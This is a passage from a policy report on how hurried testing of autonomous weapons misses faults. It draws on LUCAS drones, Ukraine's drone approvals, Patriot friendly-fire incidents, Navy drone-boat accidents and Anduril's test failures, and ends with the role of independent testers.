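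The Pentagon has nevertheless set another short timetable. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It calls for officials to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and for the command to begin limited operations by October 1. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

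None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. The command's planners also want their own acquisition powers, and it is unclear how these would fit with the portfolio manager's. Before the command opens, the Pentagon should decide who can refuse to field an unready weapon. Otherwise, each body could assume the other had checked that the weapon was ready.

### LUCAS, the best case for speed

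The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, went from a 2025 contract to combat in less than a year. It is a long-range one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* that American forces used it in strikes on Iran in February 2026. Replicator took almost as long as LUCAS to get from its announcement to its first deliveries, which included munitions already in production.

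The choice of design explains part of the speed. Iran and Russia had already launched Shaheds in large numbers, so American engineers knew that a simple, slow aircraft of this shape could carry a warhead a long way. That record was weaker evidence for the American engine, electronics and fuse, which still needed their own tests.

LUCAS may also have needed little autonomy. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone enters before launch. US Central Command has described LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, but flying itself to a fixed point would not make it an autonomous weapon under the directive. Testers of such a weapon can measure how often it arrives, how far from the point it lands and how much jamming affects its course, without having to find out whether it can tell a tank from an ambulance.

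The Pentagon has published very little about such tests, or about how many of the drones hit their targets in Iran. Combat use shows that the military was willing to rely on LUCAS, and probably that some of the drones worked. It does not show a low failure rate without figures for how many were launched and how many hit. Even a cheap drone can do harm when it misses, because one that strays off course over a city still carries its explosives.

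The Pentagon is planning to build and use LUCAS drones in new ways. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reports a $9 million contract for the company Machina to show that its robots can make the drones at remote sites. This could shorten supply lines in a war, but testers would need to check samples from each site, because a good drone from one factory is only partial evidence that another factory's drones are good.

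The Army's plans could change LUCAS more fundamentally. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes a vision of using it against targets such as enemy warships. A ship travelling at 20 knots can move 74 kilometres during a two-hour drone flight, so the drone would need new coordinates on the way, a link to an operator, or sensors and software to find the ship. If the software also chose which ship to attack, LUCAS would become an autonomous weapon, and its strikes on fixed points in Iran would be very weak evidence that it could tell a warship from a ferry.

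## Ukraine's drones, tested in combat

Ukraine has far more experience than the United States in sending cheap drones into battle without long trials. Its forces use roughly 9,000 a day, according to Steckler. Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Since 2022 the government has left most of the testing of new drones to their manufacturers and the units that fly them. Those units find common faults within days, but they are much less likely to notice the errors that would matter most in an autonomous weapon.

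### From state trials to the manufacturer's report

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve a drone. Oleksii Reznikov, the defence minister when the war began, said the army used to accept one or two models a year. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Armed Forces received seven samples of Ukrainian-made UAVs in past month* reports that the army accepted seven in 30 days under the faster wartime procedure.

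Ukraine still has a slow route for adopting new weapons. In *Adoption into service, authorization for operational use, and codification of new weapons*, its Ministry of Defence describes this route as more typical of peacetime. The state commissions a weapon, sets the specification and requires a series of tests that end in state trials. If the ministry wants a rifle barrel to last 10,000 shots, testers fire the rifle at different rates, in heat, cold and dirt. The developer has to fix any weakness and test the rifle again.

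The wartime route is called authorisation for operational use. The ministry can accept the developer's own test results if they confirm the characteristics the developer declared. In a step called codification, it also gives the drone a NATO stock number and an entry in the supply catalogue so that state bodies can buy it. Codification used to take several months, but in 2023 and 2024 the ministry cut it to 20 days and then to 10. The ten days start only when the manufacturer has submitted complete papers.

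A rule from October 2023 lowered the evidence required to approve a drone and sped up the process. According to Rubryka (2023), officials could approve a drone based on a joint test report by several departments, or just by examining its stated characteristics. Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023) reported that the first drones under the new rule were approved in a few days. Steckler gives two weeks as the shortest time for testing and approval together.

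Some checks remained. The guide for manufacturers in the Ministry of Defence's *Codification of military equipment samples* calls for a test programme and a report with evidence for every declared characteristic. A commission compares the results with the declaration. If a company later changes the design in a way that affects performance, it has to test samples that a military representative selects.

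The government then gave manufacturers more of the responsibility. *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a note by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko, dates the latest reform to March 2, 2026. Manufacturers now approve their own specifications, and the state registers them. For drones, a manufacturer's quality certificate is enough for a purchase, with no additional state oversight, according to the defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

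| | Peacetime route | Wartime route for drones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The state sets it | The manufacturer approves it |
| Tests | A full series, ending in state trials | Mostly the manufacturer's own |
| Review | The ministry decides after the state trials | The ministry evaluates the product, largely from documents |
| Quality of delivered drones | State quality assurance | The manufacturer's certificate |
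| Time | Often years | As little as two weeks |

State buyers still check their suppliers. StateWatch's *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026), a comparison of how Ukrainian agencies buy drones, describes the checks made by the Defence Procurement Agency, the largest buyer. The agency checks whether a Ukrainian company can make the quantity it offers and repay its advance, though a company could pass the capacity check and still make a poor drone. The agency can also order technical inspections of foreign companies' products.

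The main weakness of this system is that it tests drones against the manufacturer's own claims. A company can state that its drone flies 20 kilometres and prove it over a quiet field near Kyiv. The test report would be accurate but of little use to a unit facing Russian jammers. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a regiment of drone units, complained that "even a stool flies in Kyiv" and told manufacturers to come at least as far as Kramatorsk, near the front. LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) quotes this and similar complaints from other soldiers.

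Units therefore do much of the real testing, and the government has given them more power to act on what they find. In July 2025 it began trying out DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where brigades choose drones and the state pays. Twelve brigades received 38,683 drones in the first two months, on average ten days after ordering. The ministry planned to buy 70 percent of the military's drones this way in 2026. Central purchases can take months, and a defence official told the Odessa Journal that technical requirements change almost every one to three months. A centrally bought drone can therefore be out of date when it reaches a unit, even if it passed a good test.

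### How fibre-optic drones reached the front

Fibre-optic drones were first developed to solve pilots' most common problem, jamming that cut the radio link. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Steckler reports that some senior Ukrainians resisted the idea at first because it seemed low-tech. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Russia surprised Ukraine by adopting these drones on a large scale in 2024.

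Ukrainian manufacturers already had early versions of fiber-optic drones. Ukrinform's *Ukraine completes testing phase for fiber-optic drones* describes one that could fly just over five kilometres with a payload of about two kilograms. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry showcases fiber optic-controlled FPV drones* reports that the defence ministry held a demonstration of more than ten models on January 2, 2025.

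Brave1, the state programme that has supported new military technology since April 2023, then ran a trial and announced the results on April 1, 2025. More than 15 manufacturers had flown their drones over a course of more than 20 kilometres, with obstacles and a simulated attack at the end (Interfax-Ukraine, *Developers from Brave1 conduct first tests of FPV drones on fiber optics*, 2025). The first Ukrainian models had managed only 5 to 10 kilometres, according to Babel's *For the first time FPV drones on fiber optics were tested*.

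Approvals followed quickly, with the ministry approving nearly 40 fibre-optic models in the first months of 2025, about 15 of them in April, as Khomenko reports in *Ukraine Rolls Out 40 Fiber-Optic Drone Models Immune to Russian Electronic Warfare*. The Defence Procurement Agency's contracts supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones that year. By April 2026 the military had received at least 344,000 more, which is more than 92 percent of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

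Units then had a new problem with the drones. Some companies made only the drone and others only the spool of fibre, so units received drones, spools and control stations separately and had to put them together. Ihor Raikov, who heads the drone service of a National Guard brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers "glued, soldered and improvised", but many drones still crashed for no obvious reason. Manufacturers later began supplying complete systems. A company flying its own matched parts at a Brave1 trial would probably not have discovered this problem.

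Other faults came from production. Most Ukrainian companies wind the fibre on homemade machines, and a kink or uneven winding can ruin a spool. Even a momentary power cut can spoil a batch. In January 2026 a drone commander described a vehicle making three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Testing a prototype would not catch these faults, because the prototype's spool may have been perfect. Catching them requires checking samples from each batch, which the state now largely leaves to the manufacturer.

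Pilots still wanted more of these drones. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that the drones now make up 70 percent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Such high demand is good evidence that the cable solves a real problem. But pilots steer these drones themselves, so their success, like Skycutter's in the American competition, is no evidence that software for picking targets works.

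### The estimate for AI guidance

Another answer to jamming is AI guidance, software that can finish the flight if the radio link fails. The best-known estimate of how much it helps comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar put the drones' success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without the software and 70 to 80 percent with it.

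The estimate mostly measures whether drones reach their targets. Bondar adds that precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point on the target. A drone that explodes two metres from a tank might count as a success but leave the tank working. The figure also does not measure whether the software can choose the right target, because the drones were semi-autonomous and people still made the decisions to attack.

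Bondar's study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Some of them knew the drones extremely well, but the manufacturers also had products to sell. The report's summary doesn't give the number of flights or establish that drones with and without the software faced similar targets, jamming and weather. If units saved the drones with the software for stationary vehicles on clear days, some of the improvement came from the choice of mission. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI-guided drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

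The report's numbers are only roughly consistent. It says the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent, but a rise from 10 percent would be seven- or eightfold. The report also says one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. That follows from much the same success rates, so it adds little independent support. Breaking Defense and Steckler both repeat the estimate without new measurements.

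The software probably helps a great deal, because jamming often cuts the link near the target. Even a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent would halve the number of drones a unit needs for each success. But an official should not use 70 or 80 percent in a calculation as if testers had measured it.

More recent figures show how widely Ukraine uses drones but do not isolate the effect of AI. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones (*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). In September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones carried out more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Both figures would be the same even if pilots fully controlled most of these drones.

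Steckler was still using the 2025 estimate in August 2026. By then the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law was selling guidance modules for $300 per drone. In January its chief executive had described the state of swarming as "overstated", which is fairly persuasive because the company has a commercial interest in promoting drone autonomy.

### Defects, fraud and friendly jamming

In September 2025 Serhii Sternenko, who runs a large charity that supplies drones, said that up to 60 percent of the FPV drones the state ordered were unusable or needed major reworking. He blamed slow deliveries and the General Staff's choice of models (Haladei, 2025, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*). A sergeant in the 3rd Assault Brigade told LB.ua that the brigade checks every drone it receives and has to modify half of them.

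Sternenko's figure is one campaigner's estimate, and the brigade's includes drones that work but use the wrong radio frequency for its part of the front, so neither is a true defect rate. Another commander explained that a brigade with 10,000 identical drones might fly a hundred successfully before the enemy found a countermeasure. Fitting a new part for 4,000 hryvnias (about $100) then made more sense than losing a drone worth 20,000 to 25,000.

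These repairs also change the drones that the unit flies. The ministry's procedure requires new tests after certain design changes, but a technician who solders in a different transmitter near the front is unlikely to follow it. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* describes one workshop that refits more than a thousand outdated or faulty drones a month. For a piloted drone, a short flight may be enough to check that the repair hasn't broken anything. But if a technician replaces the camera on a drone that recognises targets, a short flight shows only that the drone still flies, not that it still recognises targets.

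Some bad drones were allegedly the result of fraud. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, accused the director of a drone company of stealing almost a third of the money from contracts for 1,000 FPV drones, worth about $395,000. Investigators said the company had fitted cheap cameras and video transmitters. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems* reports complaints about warheads, which a pilot cannot easily check. A quality certificate gives little protection when the company that signs it also saves money by using worse parts.

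Ukrainian forces also disrupt their own drones. Hundreds of systems may operate on the same part of the front, and Steckler describes frequent friendly fire and interference between frequencies. A drone that passes a test on its own can fail when a neighbouring unit switches on its jammer. Testers need to test it alongside the other equipment that troops use, and repeat the test when that equipment changes.

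Steckler writes that American drones with multimillion-dollar backing also struggled in Ukraine early in the war. One was the Switchblade, whose initial testing had not prepared it for such heavy electronic warfare. Some American firms later did better by developing and testing their products in Ukraine. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have supplied interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions.

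Good evidence about Russian testing is scarcer. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, gives dates for the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with software for homing in on targets. Its developers first presented and tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production the following May. Eleven months is fast by American standards, but it doesn't suggest that they skipped testing altogether.

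Russia also has quality problems. Tom's Hardware's *Russian-made Shahed drones are disintegrating in the air before reaching their targets* cites a report that Shahed strikes had become less effective since October 2025, partly because of poor workmanship. Better Ukrainian defences could explain much of the decline. Russia has avoided one of Ukraine's difficulties with fibre-optic drones by ordering ready-wound spools from China and adapting its drones to fit them.

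### What a unit learns from combat

Combat is a very good test for failures that are frequent and visible. If a third of a batch will not take off, or the video breaks up two kilometres away, the unit finds out the same day. Ordinary soldiers fly the drones against real jamming and the enemy's latest tactics, conditions that are hard to reproduce on a test range. Veres said that if a product was no longer relevant, its manufacturer would rework it for free or the regiment would stop buying from it.

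A unit learns much less from a drone that never returns. Suppose it launches 100 attack drones and sees 40 hit their targets. The other 60 may have been lost to jamming, broken fibres, weak batteries, pilots' mistakes or some combination of these, and nobody can examine the wreckage. According to Veres, every second manufacturer blames the pilot. That may sometimes be right, but without flight records neither the manufacturer nor the pilot can prove what went wrong.

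AI guidance makes this problem worse. The software often takes over when the link fails, which is also when the pilot may lose the video. Unless another drone films the attack, the unit may not know whether the drone hit the target, missed it or turned towards something else.

Rare faults are also easy to overlook. An officer told the Ukrainian News Agency that one unit needed 2,200 to 2,500 FPV drones a month (*AFU facing shortage of FPV drones*). At that rate, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flights would appear in the unit about every four months and would probably look like an ordinary loss. Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, so if they all had the fault, it would occur almost daily across the front. To find it, someone would have to collect comparable reports from every unit and look for the pattern.

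Attacks on the wrong targets are harder still to count. A drone that hits a tank another crew has already destroyed can look successful on video. If a drone hits a civilian car behind Russian lines, Ukrainians may be unable to visit the scene. Ukraine awards units points for verified destruction of Russian targets, and units can exchange these points for drones and other equipment. This should produce useful records of successful strikes, but units get no similar reward for recording mistakes.

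As long as pilots choose the targets, many of these mistakes are human errors and are little evidence of how well the drone works. Recording them would still be useful. An army that wanted to let software choose targets would need to know how often pilots attacked the wrong thing in the same conditions to tell whether the software was safer.

### Cheap drones and human pilots

Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the danger of fielding technology that fails at the front. The soldier was unconcerned and replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude is sensible for a drone that costs about $500 and, when it fails, usually just misses its target. The unit can try another company's drone the next day.

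But Ukraine has been more cautious about replacing pilots. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and kept recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, whereas Bondar found that people could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. If those features could fully replace a pilot's skills, Ukraine would have a strong reason to skip the longer training.

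Steckler's explanation is that people still outperform the available autonomous systems, and that soldiers accept less unreliability when a failure could do more harm. Limited supply may also be a reason. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Ukraine's quick approvals are mostly evidence about weapons for which a person still chooses the target.

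### What other countries can copy

A country at peace can copy Ukraine's way of buying drones more easily than its way of testing them. It can give units money to choose among several models, order small batches and let soldiers speak directly to engineers, but it cannot easily reproduce thousands of flights a day against an enemy trying to stop them. Its soldiers may also be reluctant to crash enough drones to learn much, and Steckler notes that most American training areas cannot support routine flying and crashing.

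Sending drones to Ukraine gives a manufacturer better evidence of how they handle jamming than most test ranges can. But that evidence comes from flights against Russian equipment, over Ukrainian terrain, by Ukrainian pilots, who have had far more practice than most foreign soldiers. A buyer expecting a war at sea or in the tropics would need to repeat the tests whose results depend on distance, weather or the enemy's equipment. It should also ask how many drones were launched and how many were lost, because even a drone that usually fails could have a list of successful missions.

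Expensive systems are much less suited to testing in combat. A unit could buy about 200 FPV drones for the $100,000 price of one Switchblade, and an army cannot discard an air-defence battery because its first few shots failed. The American THAAD missile-defence system began tests in 1995, three years after its contract. It failed repeatedly, and its manufacturer later blamed rushed development and poor quality control. The Army did not receive its first system until 2008.

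Ukraine has also had to be patient with expensive equipment. The United States agreed in May 2023 to the transfer of F-16 fighters, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine took several more months to fly them consistently, and had crashes linked to pilot error in that time. It needed the jets as urgently as it needed drones, but it had few to lose and its pilots needed long training.

Steckler suggests that trials by soldiers may be enough for cheap systems with narrow uses, while platforms for complex operations need closer scrutiny. Price is only a rough guide to how much scrutiny a system needs. A $300 module could one day turn a $500 drone into an autonomous weapon. A unit could easily afford to lose that drone, but if the drone attacked an ambulance, the unit could stop using it only after people had died.

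## Faults that hurried testing misses and how they show

Soldiers quickly notice when a drone will not take off, but they may not notice a rare error in choosing targets until it kills someone. Sometimes testers find such an error, but the military uses the weapon in war without correcting it. This happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

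The Army had fielded Patriot in 1984 and upgraded it several times since, so the weapon itself was not rushed. The rush came later, when a battery went into action before all its equipment had arrived and commanders changed a firing procedure mid-war.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). An operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it, so in that mode it meets the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

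John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

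In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the Patriot air defense system against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very confident in the system. It then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

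The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory causes. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft's IFF had passed a ground check before the flight but had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

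The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about the aircraft around them. They also lacked one set of IFF codes. The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that its software was acting alone.

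The crew had about a minute to decide, according to a formal British inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, but the inquiry's figure is probably better because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

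Ordinary flying would rarely have exposed such an error. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, or one mistaken shootdown per 20,500 flights. At that rate, a test with 300 ordinary flights would have had about a 1.5 percent chance of producing one. The two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 occasions on which American Patriot units fired, but an official who saw only the per-flight rate would think the problem negligible.

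Testers can find rare errors like this much faster by staging the situations likely to cause them. In this case, they could have disconnected a battery's launchers and had a friendly aircraft descend towards it with its IFF switched off.

### The F/A-18 and the emergency fix

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was a sensible precaution because it gave commanders a second look at each target. It also meant that a routine order to ready a launcher could now let the system fire automatically.

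Electromagnetic interference caused a radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, but found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

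An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. The director either did not know or had forgotten what the order would now do. A short rehearsal of the new procedure, with the launchers disconnected, might have made the order's effect obvious. It would have served the same purpose as a regression test after a software change.

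The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission first, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, but luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

### Who knew about the faults

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that air-defence systems shared too little information and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

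The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and had almost certainly stopped at least eight. The board therefore recommended better identification, protected return routes for aircraft and more operator control, rather than taking Patriot out of service.

Hawley's 2007 review of 20 years of assessments found that a series of operational tests had also revealed the software's classification errors. Developers did not fully correct the errors in later upgrades, and warnings about them did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Evaluators often attributed human mistakes to training that could be improved later, but the training was seldom improved.

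The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could. There was good reason to doubt that they could. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

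Hawley warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. One of the Army's investigators later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of that claim, but the 2007 review criticises Hawley's own profession for missing the problem, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and operator control.

### The same mistakes in the next test

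The Army developed a software upgrade, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults seen in the 2003 war. The upgrade's operational test again produced lost tracks, broken network links and mistaken shots at friendly aircraft.

Hawley's team, which took part in the test, found the results hard to interpret because the soldiers had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Test planners also rewrote some test events to work around the soldiers' weaknesses. Hawley borrows GAO's term "hollow test" for a trial that meets the requirement to hold a test but adds little knowledge. Better statistics afterwards cannot separate the system's faults from the crew's inexperience.

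The team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the upgrade, with a promise of repairs later. The request mostly left out the human problems, partly because the Army's independent evaluator could require a repair plan for faulty equipment but believed it could not require one from the commands responsible for training.

By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could make errors, had added oversight of firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

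### Drone boats off California

The US Navy's two drone-boat accidents of 2025 happened during tests, with no serious injuries reported. On June 23, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

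DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the unmanned vessel had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added new procedures, but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. Either way, a physical switch that isolates the engine during towing would protect the people nearby.

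The following month, the Navy held a test to showcase the Pentagon's top drone boats, from rival companies Saronic and BlackSea. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into it at speed. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat hitting a wave and riding up just before the crash.

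The collision became public in August, when Reuters obtained videos of it. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomous software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. It gave no reason, so the pause is only weak evidence that L3Harris's software was at fault.

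If the source is right, at least part of the problem arose where different companies' products had to work together. In April, the Navy had publicised a successful demonstration of software controlling BlackSea's boats, and BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month. An update might fix the software on boats already delivered, but until then it would be hard to justify letting crews work near them.

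### Anduril's failures and its reply

Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, faced similar reports in November 2025, when Reuters revealed that two of its Altius drones had failed in Air Force tests that month. One fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres and the other spiralled and crashed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Earlier that year, a Ghost X, its small uncrewed helicopter, had crashed during Army training in Germany. DroneXL (2025) reports that Anduril blamed a rotor fault and said it had fixed it, while an Army officer said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold.

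The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that in May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle. This may have been a safety feature working as designed, since a boat that isn't following instructions does less harm when it stops. But a stopped boat is also an obstacle, as the July collision showed, and in battle it would be an easy target.

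Anduril replied that failing in tests is how it learns. The title of the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) comes from that kind of admission. This is a good answer for a prototype, because a crash on an empty range leaves wreckage and flight data for engineers to study. Ukrainian units rarely get these from a drone lost at the front. If a company's tests produced no crashes for a year, a reviewer should ask whether they were difficult enough. Two crashes are also hard to judge without knowing how many flights there were.

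The answer is less convincing for the Altius, because Anduril had already sent about 100 of them to Ukraine in 2023. If the drones that crashed in 2025 had the same parts and software as those in service, the soldiers using them needed to know about the fault at once. If they were a new version, the crashes are much weaker evidence against the older ones.

Ukrainian soldiers found that Anduril's Ghost drone performed poorly when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Testers could have looked for this fault before the drone entered service. Anduril could still learn from the failure, but soldiers lacked a working drone in the meantime.

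Calling an event a test therefore does not establish that it served its purpose. A failed test did so if it happened before troops relied on the weapon, if it put nobody in unnecessary danger, and if someone changed the weapon or its use as a result. The July collision met these conditions only partly, because the Navy discovered the fault while trying to show off the boats. The PDB-6 test revealed the danger to friendly aircraft, but pressure to release the upgrade anyway put much of the benefit of that finding at risk.

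### A Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage told the New York Times. They said operators had sent the drone to the station, where its software was to choose the target itself. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone exploded after failing to get around a building.

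On this account the drone was an autonomous weapon, but its choice of target did not clearly cause the deaths. People had sent it to a petrol station in a city, and a successful strike on a propane tank might have killed more civilians. The fault the investigators described was in steering around an obstacle. Their account comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed that the computer in photographs of the recovered hardware was an Nvidia product.

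There is no public evidence of how Russia tested the drone. If it was experimental, the attack may have been a trial. Investigators found no remote-control antennas on other Russian drones carrying the same type of computer. If this one had none either, its makers probably received no video of its last seconds and may have learned about the building from Ukrainian reports.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

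These cases are too few and too different to estimate a failure rate from, but a reviewer who asked for the right records could have foreseen many of the problems.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault with no date for its repair | Patriot's classification errors and unreliable IFF | Every open fault, with a deadline and a named person responsible |
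| A fielded version that differs from the tested one | A Patriot battery in action without its communications equipment | Software versions, equipment and crew training, compared side by side |
| A change without a regression test | The new launcher procedure before the F/A-18 was lost | Results of earlier tests repeated since the latest change |
| Crews told to trust the machine | Patriot training before 2003 | How often crews rejected the software's mistakes in trials |
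| Success counted in deliveries or completed events | Training for the PDB-6 test | The share of missions that succeeded, and a count of dangerous errors |
| Good results only when a test follows its script | Patriot tests after 2003 | Results from events the crew did not expect |

Officials need not always hold back a weapon that shows the first sign. The Pentagon knew that MRAPs could roll over, so it could warn and train drivers. Patriot crews could not work around the classification errors in the same way, because the warnings had not reached them. A reviewer should therefore ask what users know about each open fault and whether they can do anything about it in the time they will have.

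Missing regression tests are the sign with the weakest support here, since none of these inquiries blamed a software update released without them. The F/A-18 case involved a change in procedure. But autonomous weapons get new software far more often than Patriot did in 2003, so the lack of direct examples is not very reassuring.

Testers can measure how well a crew catches a weapon's errors by feeding it wrong recommendations. For example, they might slip 20 friendly aircraft, labelled as missiles, into a long exercise. If the crew rejects ten of them, human supervision halves the number of mistaken shots, but if it rejects only one, supervision prevents just 5 percent of them and the weapon is nearly as dangerous as it would be unsupervised. A programme that relies on its operators to catch errors should be able to report what share they catch.

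Counting deliveries is the easiest sign of hurried testing to spot, because officials tend to announce the numbers, as they did with Replicator. A long list of open faults can be a good sign, because a programme that has tested hard will have one. A new autonomous weapon with no known faults has probably not been tested hard.

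## Independent testers and the conditions they can set on early use

A programme office in a hurry has little reason to publicise warning signs in its own records. Testers outside the programme are freer to do so, but in the United States they cannot stop leaders from fielding a weapon. They can shape the trials, report the results to people with more power, and draft conditions that limit harm until the missing tests are done. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has had far fewer staff for this work since May 2025.

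### What an outside tester can do

DOT&E's main everyday power is to approve or reject test plans. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies in the year to September 2025. It rejected one of each because neither provided the resources to check the simulations it relied on. Approvals often came with caveats, for example that the programme should test every intended capability or cover arctic and tropical conditions. A caveat suits a hurried programme better than a rejection, since testing can usually start while the programme fills the gap.

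DOT&E also has some influence over the fastest purchases, because it sets the procedures for the short assessment that urgent acquisition still requires. It could use those procedures to require friendly drones and jamming in every assessment, or a list of untested functions. However, Congress has ruled out letting a failed assessment automatically block deployment.

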